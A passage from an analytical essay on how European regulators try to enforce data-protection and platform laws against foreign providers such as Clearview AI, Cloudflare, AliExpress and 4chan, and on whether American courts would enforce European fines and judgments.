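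This was an inventive use of the law. The GDPR gives Kamp powers over organisations that process personal data, and Apple and Google were not processing people's chats with DeepSeek. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act allows anyone to report illegal content to a hosting service, which must consider the report and tell the sender what it has decided. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can become liable for it.

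But a notice is not an order, and under Article 16(3) it counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a photograph of child abuse would easily meet that condition. It is harder to tell whether a Chinese company's data transfers break the GDPR, because that involves Chinese surveillance law and the company's contracts. Apple and Google could argue that Kamp was asking them to do a regulator's job. She could answer that, as a regulator, she had already done the examination and they only had to read her conclusions.

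Google said it was reviewing the notice. Neither company appears to have removed the app in the months that followed. Kamp's approach therefore depends on two American companies cooperating voluntarily, at least until a court decides what a regulator's notice obliges an app store to do.

### Italy's dispute with Cloudflare

Italy has gone much further against pirated football. Under a law passed in 2023, copyright owners report illegal streams through a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet companies must block the domain names and IP addresses within 30 minutes, without a judge approving each block first. The short deadline makes sense for live sport, since blocking a stream after the match has ended is useless to the broadcaster.

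It also leaves very little time to notice mistakes. In February 2024 the system blocked a Cloudflare IP address, which made many unrelated websites unavailable in Italy for several hours. That October it blocked a domain name that Google Drive uses for downloads, so people across the country could not download their own files.

Cloudflare also runs a public resolver, 1.1.1.1, which Italians can use to get around blocks by their own internet providers. So in February 2025 the Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, ordered Cloudflare to stop directing users to the reported sites. Cloudflare did not comply, and in January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of more than €14 million, about 1% of the company's worldwide turnover.

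Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company would fight the fine. He objected that no judge was involved and argued that Italy was trying to control what people in other countries could reach, because the resolver serves users worldwide. He also threatened to remove the company's servers from Italian cities and withdraw the free security services it was due to provide for the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina.

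Cloudflare could try to limit a block to Italy by having its resolver give users there different answers, much as websites geo-block visitors. But it would have to build and maintain a filter in a service it designed without one, and every country could then ask for its own blocklist. The objection about judges seems stronger, because blocking has made legal websites unreachable during football matches.

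AGCOM's order rests on Italian copyright law, although American critics sometimes present the case as an example of DSA enforcement. The DSA's own blocking procedure is almost nothing like Piracy Shield. It requires a court order, a period for comments and a crime that threatens life or safety.

The dispute also shows the limits of pressuring intermediaries. Cloudflare is easier to fine than an anonymous pirate site because it has offices and paying customers in Europe. But it is also better able to retaliate, since many Italian websites rely on it.

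### Executives and customers

On 24 August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of Telegram, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation for alleged complicity in crimes committed through the service, including drug dealing and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. He was also suspected of refusing to give investigators information that the law required. The judges released him on bail of €5 million but barred him from leaving France.

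Durov, like Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus*, could be arrested because he had entered the country. The case against him rests on French criminal law, not on the DSA, under which regulators mainly impose fines. Durov, a citizen of France, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, called it misguided to charge a chief executive with crimes that other people had committed on his platform.

In September 2024, soon after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, if the authorities made valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. Durov played down the change, but its timing suggests that the arrest influenced it. French judges later relaxed his travel restrictions and lifted them in November 2025, while the investigation continued.

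Few regulators can count on such an opportunity. An executive who knows about an investigation can simply avoid Europe, and prosecutors need evidence that the individual was personally at fault. A company's failure to write a risk assessment would not normally be enough. Arresting people also carries a much greater risk of abuse than fining companies, because governments that dislike criticism can copy the method. (In Austria, campaigners have filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's managers.)

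Regulators can instead penalise the provider's European customers, who are easier to find. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview's software unlawfully. The authority did not need to show that Swedish law applied to Clearview or collect a fine in New York. In 2023 it fined Tele2, a Swedish telephone company, 12 million kronor for using Google's visitor statistics tool in a way that sent personal data to the United States without enough protection.

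A regulator could use the same method against a company in Lyon that sent its customers' data to DeepSeek. The method works best when the foreign provider sells to businesses or public bodies. Regulators cannot use it against people who use a chatbot at home, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. It therefore puts little pressure on the provider of a free app with millions of private users and no business customers in Europe.

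### Asking foreign regulators for help

The remaining option is to ask a regulator in the provider's own country to act. Article 50 of the GDPR requires the Commission and the national authorities to develop such cooperation, including help with investigations and information exchange. But a foreign regulator can use only its domestic powers, and usually has no duty to use them for a European regulator. Captain Compliance's *Unlocking Global Data Protection* summarises a later report by Kastlová, which found that binding agreements are scarce and that authorities make limited use of the arrangements they have.

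In the United States, the most useful contact is generally the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and deals with privacy in most parts of the economy. Kastlová notes that the FTC can demand documents and witness statements, and go to court if a company refuses, but can't inspect the company's premises. The FTC has signed non-binding memoranda on mutual help with the Irish authority (2013) and the Dutch one (2019). California has its own privacy agency, which may also cooperate with foreign regulators.

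A newer arrangement, the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement, began in October 2023 and is open to data protection authorities everywhere. Members can ask one another for information or run joint investigations, but they can refuse, for example if a request does not fit their own country's law or if they have no interest in the matter.

Some American companies have made privacy promises that the FTC can enforce. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, companies can publicly commit to a set of privacy principles in order to receive personal data from Europe. If a company breaks them, a European authority can refer the case to the FTC. But the principles differ from the GDPR, and the FTC acts under American rules. It will not collect a fine imposed by a European authority.

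Prosecutors have an advantage over data protection authorities because treaties on criminal matters are binding. The EU and the United States have had such a treaty since 2003, alongside agreements between the United States and individual member states. An administrative authority can also ask for help under the 2003 treaty, but only if it expects its investigation to lead to a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors, and most GDPR breaches lead to neither.

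Foreign governments may also doubt that the EU should be regulating the company. Kastlová points out that effects at home are supposed to be *substantial* to justify regulating conduct abroad. The GDPR has no such requirement and can apply to a company that targets only a few people in the EU. She considers this reach "controversial at best" in international law and thinks other countries are therefore more likely to refuse to recognise it. The case for helping EU regulators is stronger when the company has also broken its own country's law.

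The Dutch authority's memorandum with the FTC covers only practices that are the same as, or substantially similar to, those the other country prohibits. That would have been a problem in the Locatefamily.com case even if the site was American, because the authority had fined it for not appointing a representative in the EU, which no American law requires. A complaint about publishing people's home addresses might have had a better chance.

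## Do foreign providers pay, comply or leave?

Foreign providers with a large European business mostly comply, even while they fight a fine in court. Small providers with few European customers often block European visitors instead, and a few carry on as before. A company can also change its service without paying the fine, or the reverse.

### Clearview AI

In May 2021, campaigners complained about Clearview AI, the American face-search company, to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and Britain, as Fortune (2021) reported. Four EU authorities later fined the company. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million in 2022. The French authority, the CNIL, also threatened a penalty of €100,000 for every day that Clearview disobeyed its order, and in 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million, or 52 days' worth. In September 2024, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €30.5 million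 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continued. The sums imposed total €95.7 million, and the full additional Dutch penalty would bring that to just over €100 million.

The authorities gave much the same reasons. Clearview had no legal ground for collecting people's photographs and turning their faces into searchable vectors. The GDPR forbids using data that identifies people by their bodies unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Clearview had also not told people that it held their pictures, and had not properly handled requests to see or erase them.

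Austria's authority also ruled against Clearview, after one person complained. It ordered the company to delete that person's data and appoint an EU representative but imposed no fine or ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, objected that the decision seemed to treat the processing as illegal only for people who complained.

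Clearview did not challenge any of the EU decisions, according to noyb. It has fought only in Britain, where the courts are still considering whether its work counts as monitoring. This is a little odd, because the British fine is smaller than any of the four EU fines. By not challenging the EU fines, the company gave up the chance to have judges reduce or cancel them, but it also saved the legal costs of contesting fines it did not intend to pay.

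After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the GDPR did not apply because the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the regulation. But the GDPR still applies if Clearview monitors people in the EU, even without an office or customers there.

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, also argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal whether someone is a French citizen. That is true of most photographs, but the GDPR's protection does not depend on citizenship. Some pictures also come with good clues to the person's location, such as the web address of a local newspaper. In a German case, Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove someone it has been told about.

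### Trying to deliver the bill

The four authorities have had great difficulty even delivering their decisions to Clearview. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, reports that the Greek authority sent its decision to the foreign ministry, which passed it to the Greek consulate in New York, where the company lists its legal address. A consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine, recorded that "no representative showed up to receive it".

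Italy tried going through its consulate in New York but received no reply. In 2024 the Italian state's lawyers advised the country's data protection authority to hire an American law firm. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, sent Clearview a formal order in 2021, which the company did not answer. Nobody from Clearview attended the 2022 hearing about its fine.

In Greece, the tax authority normally collects such fines. A spokesperson for the data protection authority told Solomon that the authority could not register this one for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. When the investigation appeared in April 2025, Clearview had paid nothing to anyone. It still had not paid in October, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*.

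A study for the European Data Protection Board had warned in 2021, before the first of the four fines, that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad. Many countries, including the United States, treat another state's administrative fines as matters of public law and do not enforce them unless a treaty requires it. The study recommended formal agreements with foreign regulators and suggested handling serious breaches in the same way as cross-border crimes. "We don't expect to get the payment," one Greek official told the journalists. The Greek officials had considered a reprimand but chose a €20 million fine for its symbolic weight.

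The fines have failed to shame Clearview into changing. By October 2025 the company claimed to have more than 60 billion images, about three times as many as three years earlier. The regulators have done better at keeping its service out of Europe. Clearview says that it has no EU customers, and the Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that using the software could lead to large penalties. But Clearview can still sell American police access to images of Europeans.

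Americans who sued Clearview at home got further. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a class-action settlement that gave the people in Clearview's database 23% of the company, a stake then worth around $50 million. Critics faulted the settlement because it did not stop Clearview from collecting images of faces and the stake may turn out to be worth little. Still, Clearview negotiated because an American court could have seized its assets.

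### The criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025, noyb tried another method, filing a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties for breaches, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some breaches crimes. Max Schrems, who leads noyb, said that countries run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bicycles.

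A criminal case has advantages over a fine because prosecutors can target managers personally and use procedures that work across the EU, including the European arrest warrant. A Clearview executive who landed in Paris or Madrid could then be arrested, as Pavel Durov of Telegram was under French law.

But the case is harder to prove than a breach of the GDPR. Section 63 requires an intention to make an unlawful profit or to harm someone's right to data protection. The person must also have a legitimate interest in keeping the data secret, and Austrian law generally recognises no such interest in data available to everyone. Clearview would argue that it copied public photographs. Prosecutors could give what seems a reasonable answer, that the photographs were public but the vectors, which let a stranger find out whose face it is, were not.

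The maximum sentence is one year in prison, which is just long enough for a European arrest warrant. American extradition treaties generally cover only offences punishable by *more* than a year, so executives would mostly be at risk from the complaint if they travelled to Europe. As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges or a decision to drop the case.

The Dutch authority is taking a similar approach without using criminal law. It told Solomon that it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable for the company's breaches. It has also asked legislators to consider criminal penalties and ways of enforcing fines outside the EU. In June 2026, *60 miliard tváří*, by the Czech journalist Julie Vlačihová, still described the case as a test of Europe's enforcement tools that was not going well.

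### AliExpress

AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, has 193 million users in the EU, according to South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026). Unlike Clearview, it depends on delivering parcels to Europeans, and customs officers, couriers and banks can all interfere with that business.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million under the DSA, the largest fine under that law so far. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives two main grounds. The company had not properly assessed the risk that traders would sell illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods on its site, and had not done enough to reduce it.

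Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings. It judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look good, while its own tests showed that unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks after being flagged. Meanwhile, its recommendation system promoted illegal products to shoppers. Traders avoided stricter checks by putting goods in the wrong category, and sellers who were caught often kept trading because AliExpress did not apply its own penalties.

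The Commission ordered AliExpress to fix these problems and submit an action plan by 20 October 2026, according to Eunews (2026). Under Article 75 of the DSA, a board of national regulators then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough. If AliExpress submitted its plan on the deadline, that decision would be due around 20 December.

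AliExpress said it was surprised by the fine and would appeal (Nieuws.nl, *AliExpress gaat in beroep tegen EU-boete van 550 miljoen euro*, 2026). Neither the company nor the Commission appears to have said whether AliExpress has paid. An appeal does not automatically suspend a fine, but a company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while the court considers the case. If AliExpress has done that, the fine is secured even though the EU has not yet received the money. An unpaid fine should therefore not always count as an enforcement failure.

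The €550 million fine was modest for a company of Alibaba's size. It was less than 0.5% of the company's annual turnover of about €120 billion, and came to €2.85 per EU user. The DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would be €7.2 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover. The Commission accepted some mitigating circumstances, including the novelty of the law.

The threat of further penalties probably matters more. If AliExpress does not carry out the order, the Commission can add daily penalties. Calculated on the whole Alibaba group's turnover, these could reach about €16 million a day. At that rate, the company would owe another €550 million in five weeks.

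AliExpress had already given way on other points. In June 2025 the Commission accepted and made binding a set of promises about matters such as the transparency of its advertising and recommendations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. On the same day it announced its preliminary view that the company was breaking the rules on illegal products. So AliExpress was settling one part of the case while contesting another, which is normal for a large company with good lawyers. Clearview did neither in the EU. (The social network X, the first company to be fined under the DSA, is a more political case.)

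### What happened to British fines

The EU has not published an overall count of foreign providers that pay their fines. The best available figures come from Britain, whose Online Safety Act (2023) requires online services to protect users from illegal content and to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. The act also applies to foreign services with links to Britain. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine providers up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

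Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's director for online safety, told a parliamentary committee in a letter of 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Those two had been fined an average of £67,500, and the other nine more than ten times as much on average. Earlier in the year, Ofcom had collected about the same proportion, £55,000 out of more than £3 million, according to LBC.

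Information about what the fined sites did next is less reliable. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told another committee on 20 October that four of the sites had geo-blocked Britain and three were still running unchanged, according to the political blog Guido Fawkes, as quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Guido Fawkes refers to eleven fines, but Griffiths's letter shows that eleven is the number of providers. If those seven sites each belong to a different provider, up to four other providers may have stayed available in Britain and made changes.

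Some foreign providers have complied, and at least one has left. AVS introduced age checks on its pornography sites but had not paid its fine when Ofcom, the UK regulator, discussed the case earlier in 2026. In September Ofcom fined another pornography provider £730,000, and the site added age checks, according to Ofcom (2026). The provider of fapello.com blocked British visitors instead, but Ofcom (2026) still fined it £630,000 in July for its earlier failings.

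Ofcom considers such cases at least partial successes. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours". A British child can no longer easily open a site that blocks Britain or checks ages, whether or not its owner has paid. The argument is right, even though a regulator that collects few fines has an obvious interest in making it. But it matters more that three of the eleven providers neither paid nor changed anything.

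The count excludes sites that respond before Ofcom fines them. Ofcom investigated several file-sharing services that people used to distribute child sexual abuse material. According to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*, it closed its cases against four of them in October 2025 after they blocked Britain, while two others introduced software to detect known abuse images. Ofcom reported in *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) that it had persuaded nine more sites with harmful content to act without a formal investigation. Seven blocked Britain and two added age checks. In total, eleven of these services left and four complied.

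A figure from Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who represents the message board 4chan against Ofcom, also suggests that few sites simply refuse. Byrne writes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He does not say what the others did. He is not neutral, but because he opposes Ofcom, he would have had good reason to mention more refusals.

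Griffiths said that Ofcom had begun with small services that posed specific risks, and that the vast majority of them were based abroad. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay and to have assets in Britain. The British count is therefore a poor guide to how Google would respond to a European regulator, though a decent one to how an obscure foreign pornography site does.

Collecting the rest will be slow. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If not, Ofcom often has to ask foreign police and private investigators to find the owners and their money. Some providers have registered in countries that require little information about who owns a company, apparently to make this harder. Dawes told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be "a point at which we have to accept" that Ofcom could not recover the money.

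Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, or to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it, only while the site is breaking its duties, not just because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might extend these powers to unpaid fines. The threat could work on a site that still earns money in Britain, but it would do little to one that has already blocked British visitors. Blocking a site that had since added proper age checks would also punish it after it had complied. Griffiths answers that the power would also deter other providers from ignoring fines.

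### Leaving Europe

The clearest evidence of providers leaving the EU comes from American newspapers. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, many of them began showing European visitors a notice that their sites were unavailable. Joseph O'Connor, a British web archivist, kept a list of sites that blocked EU visitors. Jeff South reported in Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, that O'Connor had found over 1,000 American news sites still doing so more than two months after the GDPR took effect. About a third of the 100 largest American newspapers blocked European visitors, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*.

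The second figure is more useful, because O'Connor's list does not show what proportion of American news sites blocked European visitors. The thousand sites also represent far fewer than a thousand decisions, because newspaper chains such as Lee Enterprises and GateHouse Media owned many of them and blocked Europe across their titles. A Lee spokesman told Nieman Lab that traffic from Europe was "de minimis" (too small to matter), which was no doubt true for a newspaper in Iowa that sells advertising to local car dealers.

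Other publishers kept serving European readers. *USA Today* offered them a simpler version of its site without the usual tracking, and the *Washington Post* sold them a more expensive subscription without advertising. These papers had more European readers than the publishers that left, or at least more reason to want them.

The response among mobile apps was much larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This differs from geo-blocking because the apps vanished from the store altogether. Many had hardly any users, and some may have come from developers in Europe, who could not escape the law by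 blocking European users.

For AI products there is no comparable count, only individual cases, and usually the only source for the reason behind a delay is the company itself. The best example is Meta, which said in 2024 that it would not release its new models that could handle images in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using such models directly, though they could use products that other companies had built with them.

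Meta's explanation is plausible, because it was in a dispute at the time with European data protection authorities over its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. But Meta was also campaigning against EU rules, and withholding a model was a good way to get attention. Its chatbot, Meta AI, arrived in the EU in March 2025, much later than in the United States and at first with fewer features. Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for this delay too.

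Apple gave a more specific reason in September 2025, when it left EU customers out of a feature that translates conversations through its AirPods headphones. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open some of their products to competitors. Apple argued that it needed time to let rival headphones use the feature without putting private conversations at risk. It released the feature in the EU about three months later. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the extra work took that long or Apple did not hurry. Apple was also publicly calling for the law's repeal in September.

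These were mostly delays, and all the companies kept selling their other products in Europe. No major American AI company appears to have left the EU altogether because of the AI Act. Europeans can also lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to EU law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on American AI licensing.

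### The cheapest choice

A simple cost comparison explains much of this behaviour. Complying costs a provider money for lawyers, staff and software. Leaving costs it the profit it would have earned in Europe. Ignoring the law costs it, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator collects it. A provider that cares only about money will choose the cheapest option.

The figures below are invented, and all cover a single year.

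| Provider | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Fine × chance of collection | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace with warehouses in the EU | €80 million | €900 million | €500 million × 90% = €450 million | Comply |
| Commercial tractor forum in Ohio | €60,000 | €15,000 | €200,000 × 10% = €20,000 | Leave |
| Face-search company with no EU assets | €10 million | €25 million | €100 million × 2% = €2 million | Ignore the law |

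The marketplace would comply even if it thought the regulator was quite likely to fail to collect. Ignoring the law would be cheaper only if the chance of collection were below 16%, because 16% of €500 million is €80 million.

With the fine unchanged, the face-search company would comply only if the chance of collection rose above 10%. If the chance were 2%, the fine would have to exceed €500 million to make it comply, which is far above the GDPR's maximum for a company with a small turnover. Making collection more likely is therefore more promising than raising the fine, which is presumably why the Dutch authority is looking at Clearview's directors.

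Because this company has no European customers to turn away, leaving would mean removing European faces from its database. The €25 million is what it would lose if customers elsewhere paid less for the smaller database.

The forum's choice is sensitive to the chance of collection. If that chance were below 7.5%, the owner would save money by ignoring the law. Ofcom has collected less than 2% of the value of its fines, and at that rate the forum's expected cost would be only €4,000. Four of the fined sites still blocked users in Britain, as did at least eleven other services that Ofcom contacted or investigated, although on this calculation small foreign sites should hardly ever do so.

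One reason is that the calculation includes only the fine, though a regulator can do other things. A small site depends on hosting, payment and advertising companies, some of which have European offices and may drop a troublesome customer. Its owner may want to visit Europe, or to sell the site to a buyer who will ask about unpaid fines. Many owners also prefer not to break the law. A geo-block costs very little to set up, so even a vague worry can lead an owner to use one.

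Timing also matters, because a provider pays for compliance immediately, while a fine may arrive years later or never. But a regulator can fine the same company repeatedly, and a company that leaves is still liable for what it did before, as in the case of fapello.com. A young AI company that earns little in Europe may comply because it expects to earn far more there in a few years. Many providers also have to guess whether EU law applies to them at all.

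The sum also includes only the provider's money. An American newspaper that blocks readers in Europe may lose almost no money, but someone in Spain who grew up in Chicago loses access to her hometown paper. When Clearview ignores a fine, the harm falls on the people in its database.

Some providers refuse on principle. Byrne expects Ofcom may try to have 4chan blocked in Britain, and writes that his client has "already priced that in". He thinks losing British visitors is better than complying, because the British government would then be censoring its own people without 4chan's help.

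## Will American courts enforce European decisions?

American courts will almost certainly not collect a fine for a European regulator. They can enforce a European court's award of damages to a private person, but usually not if the award penalises speech that American law protects. An American website will find it harder to get a ruling before anyone tries to collect, because foreign regulators are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States. Bills now in Congress would change that.

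### Turning a foreign judgment into an American one

A European judgment has no force of its own in the United States. The winner has to ask an American court to recognise it, usually in a state where the loser has assets. Once the court does, the judgment works like a local one, and the winner can collect from the loser's bank account. No general treaty obliges American courts to recognise European judgments. A bill before the US Congress on Chinese judgments describes recognition as "a matter of comity, not obligation".

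State law mostly governs whether American courts recognise foreign judgments. Most states have adopted one of two model statutes, from 1962 and 2005, under which judges recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money unless an exception applies. A judge must refuse if the foreign country's courts are not impartial, or if the court that issued the judgment had no proper jurisdiction over the defendant. A judge may also refuse for other reasons, such as fraud or a conflict with public policy.

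American judges apply their own standards when deciding whether a foreign court had jurisdiction, which protects the owner of the plain version of the Ohio tractor forum. A French photographer could sue the owner in Paris merely because she is French, but an American court would be very unlikely to recognise the judgment. The owner's objection to the French court's jurisdiction is much weaker for the commercial version, which sells memberships in euros. The owner can also lose that objection by arguing the merits of the case in Paris.

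### Fines

Both model statutes exclude fines and other penalties. A GDPR or DSA fine also faces a more basic obstacle because it normally comes from a regulator, not a court.

Under the exclusion, a judge may still enforce a fine if older, judge-made law allows it, but that law is no more favorable to regulators. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a penal law punishes a wrong against the public. New York law made company directors liable for the company's debts if they signed a false statement about its capital, and a creditor who had won a judgment under that law wanted to collect in Maryland. The Court held that the law was not penal in the relevant sense, because it gave a remedy to a private person whom the director had injured.

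American courts treat European regulators' fines as penalties and will not enforce them. The GDPR requires fines to be "dissuasive", and the money goes into public funds. This applies even when the case does not concern speech, so an American court would refuse to collect the Dutch fine imposed on Locatefamily.com for having no representative in the EU.

A regulator might try to get round this by suing for the unpaid fine at home first, so that it arrives in America with a court judgment for a debt. Katten's *A (Byrne &) Storm is brewing*, a law firm's note, considers this route for Ofcom, the British regulator. It points out that the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters. (The convention also leaves out defamation and privacy, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.)

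The Supreme Court rejected the same manoeuvre in 1888. Wisconsin had penalised a Louisiana insurance company, obtained a judgment from its own courts, and asked the Supreme Court to enforce it. The Court refused because the claim was still for a penalty, even after the Wisconsin courts had given judgment on it. An Irish regulator is unlikely to be treated better than a US state.

### Damages

Private claims are a more serious risk for American companies. Suppose hackers steal the card details of 400 Dutch members of the commercial forum because the owner stored them carelessly. The Dutch authority fines him €200,000, and a Dutch court awards each member €300 in compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. An American court would not enforce the fine, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse to enforce the €120,000 in awards. They are compensation, the forum sought Dutch customers, and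 careless storage of card numbers is not speech.

Orders to pay a private party for each act of disobedience, like the one the Paris court made against Yahoo, are harder to classify. The leading American case since then concerns Alan Wofsy, a San Francisco publisher who reproduced photographs of Picasso's works after a French court forbade it. Under the French order he owed 10,000 francs for each violation, and in 2012 a Paris court set the total at €2 million. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2016 that the award was not a penalty, largely because the money went to the copyright owner to protect his private rights. Wofsy also argued that the judgment offended public policy, since American law would have let him copy the pictures, but the court rejected that argument in 2022. The anti-racist associations in the Yahoo case would probably have had more trouble getting their orders enforced, because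 those orders were based on the French penal code.

Public policy is a stronger defence when the judgment penalises an opinion. In 1984 Vladimir Telnikoff wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that the BBC's Russian service employed too few people who identified with the Russian people. Vladimir Matusevitch replied in a letter that accused him of racialism, and an English jury later awarded Telnikoff £240,000 for libel. A federal court refused to enforce the award in 1995 because English libel law gave speakers much less protection than the First Amendment did.

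Some GDPR judgments would fail in the same way. If a Spanish court ordered an American newspaper to pay damages for refusing to delete an accurate report of an old bankruptcy, an American judge would very likely decline to enforce the judgment.

The model statutes don't cover orders to remove content, because these are not judgments for money. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the Canadian company Equustek, for Google to remove another company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block the order's enforcement in the United States. The judge relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Equustek is a private company, so foreign sovereign immunity did not arise.

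### The SPEECH Act

Congress has already passed one law to protect against foreign judgments, which covers libel. It grew out of a dispute between Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American writer, and Khalid bin Mahfouz, a Saudi businessman whom she had accused of financing terrorism. Her book had no British edition, but online shops had sold 23 copies in England, and he sued her there. She did not take part, and the English court awarded him damages. She asked the courts in New York to declare the judgment unenforceable, but they held that they had no jurisdiction over him. He had never tried to collect in America, but she argued that the unpaid judgment was frightening publishers away.

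Congress responded with the SPEECH Act of 2010. An American court may now enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or if an American court would have found the defendant liable anyway. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also meet American standards of fairness. A judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230. The defendant can ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable before the plaintiff tries to enforce it.

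The act would treat two defendants in the earlier French example differently. A member of the tractor forum falsely writes that a repair shop in Lyon sells stolen parts, and a French court awards the shop damages against both the member and the forum. A court in Ohio might enforce the award against the member, since a false accusation of crime can be libel in America too, but it would not enforce the award against the forum, because Section 230 protects the forum from liability for a member's post.

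Regulators' fines fall outside the act, which covers only foreign court judgments for defamation or similar claims, such as showing someone in a false light. An Ofcom fine for failing to assess risks meets neither condition. The act also doesn't cover most GDPR claims, because they can succeed even when everything published is true.

### 4chan v Ofcom

Two American companies sought a similar ruling against a regulator without relying on a special statute. In August 2025 the message board 4chan and the company Lolcow, which runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Both said they had no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States.

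Ofcom thought that the British Online Safety Act applied to 4chan because of the site's British audience, according to excerpts from the opinion published in Reason, an American magazine. The site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users were British, its second-largest audience after Americans. That is about 1.4 million people. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the site's written assessment of the risk from illegal content. According to the companies, Ofcom warned in its notice of the maximum fine and of up to two years in prison.

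4chan did not supply the document. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*), of which £450,000 was for not using age checks to keep children away from pornography.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA), nobody can sue a foreign state or its agencies in an American court unless one of the act's exceptions applies. Ofcom is formally independent of the British government, but the judge found it close enough to the state to share its immunity. The companies relied on an exception for commercial activity, which covers states that act like businesses, for example by buying goods. Contreras held that this exception did not apply because Ofcom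 had acted as a regulator.

The companies failed, the judge wrote, because they wanted to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could raise all their objections if Ofcom came to an American court to collect, and they could also challenge its decisions in Britain. One complaint was that Ofcom could threaten Americans while remaining immune. The judge answered that Congress had made that choice and could change it.

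Contreras expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights, but he described what might happen if it tried to collect a fine. Byrne, one of 4chan's lawyers, has quoted these passages at length. Contreras said that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US constitution, citing the Matusevitch case as an example. They also need not enforce foreign penalties, even ones that raise no constitutional problem. His remarks don't bind other judges because he didn't need them to decide the case, but they are the clearest recent sign of how an American court would treat a fine from Ofcom or the European Commission.

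Nobody appears to have reported an appeal by early December 2026. The usual time limit is 30 days, and on 20 October Byrne wrote that the case was over "for all practical purposes".

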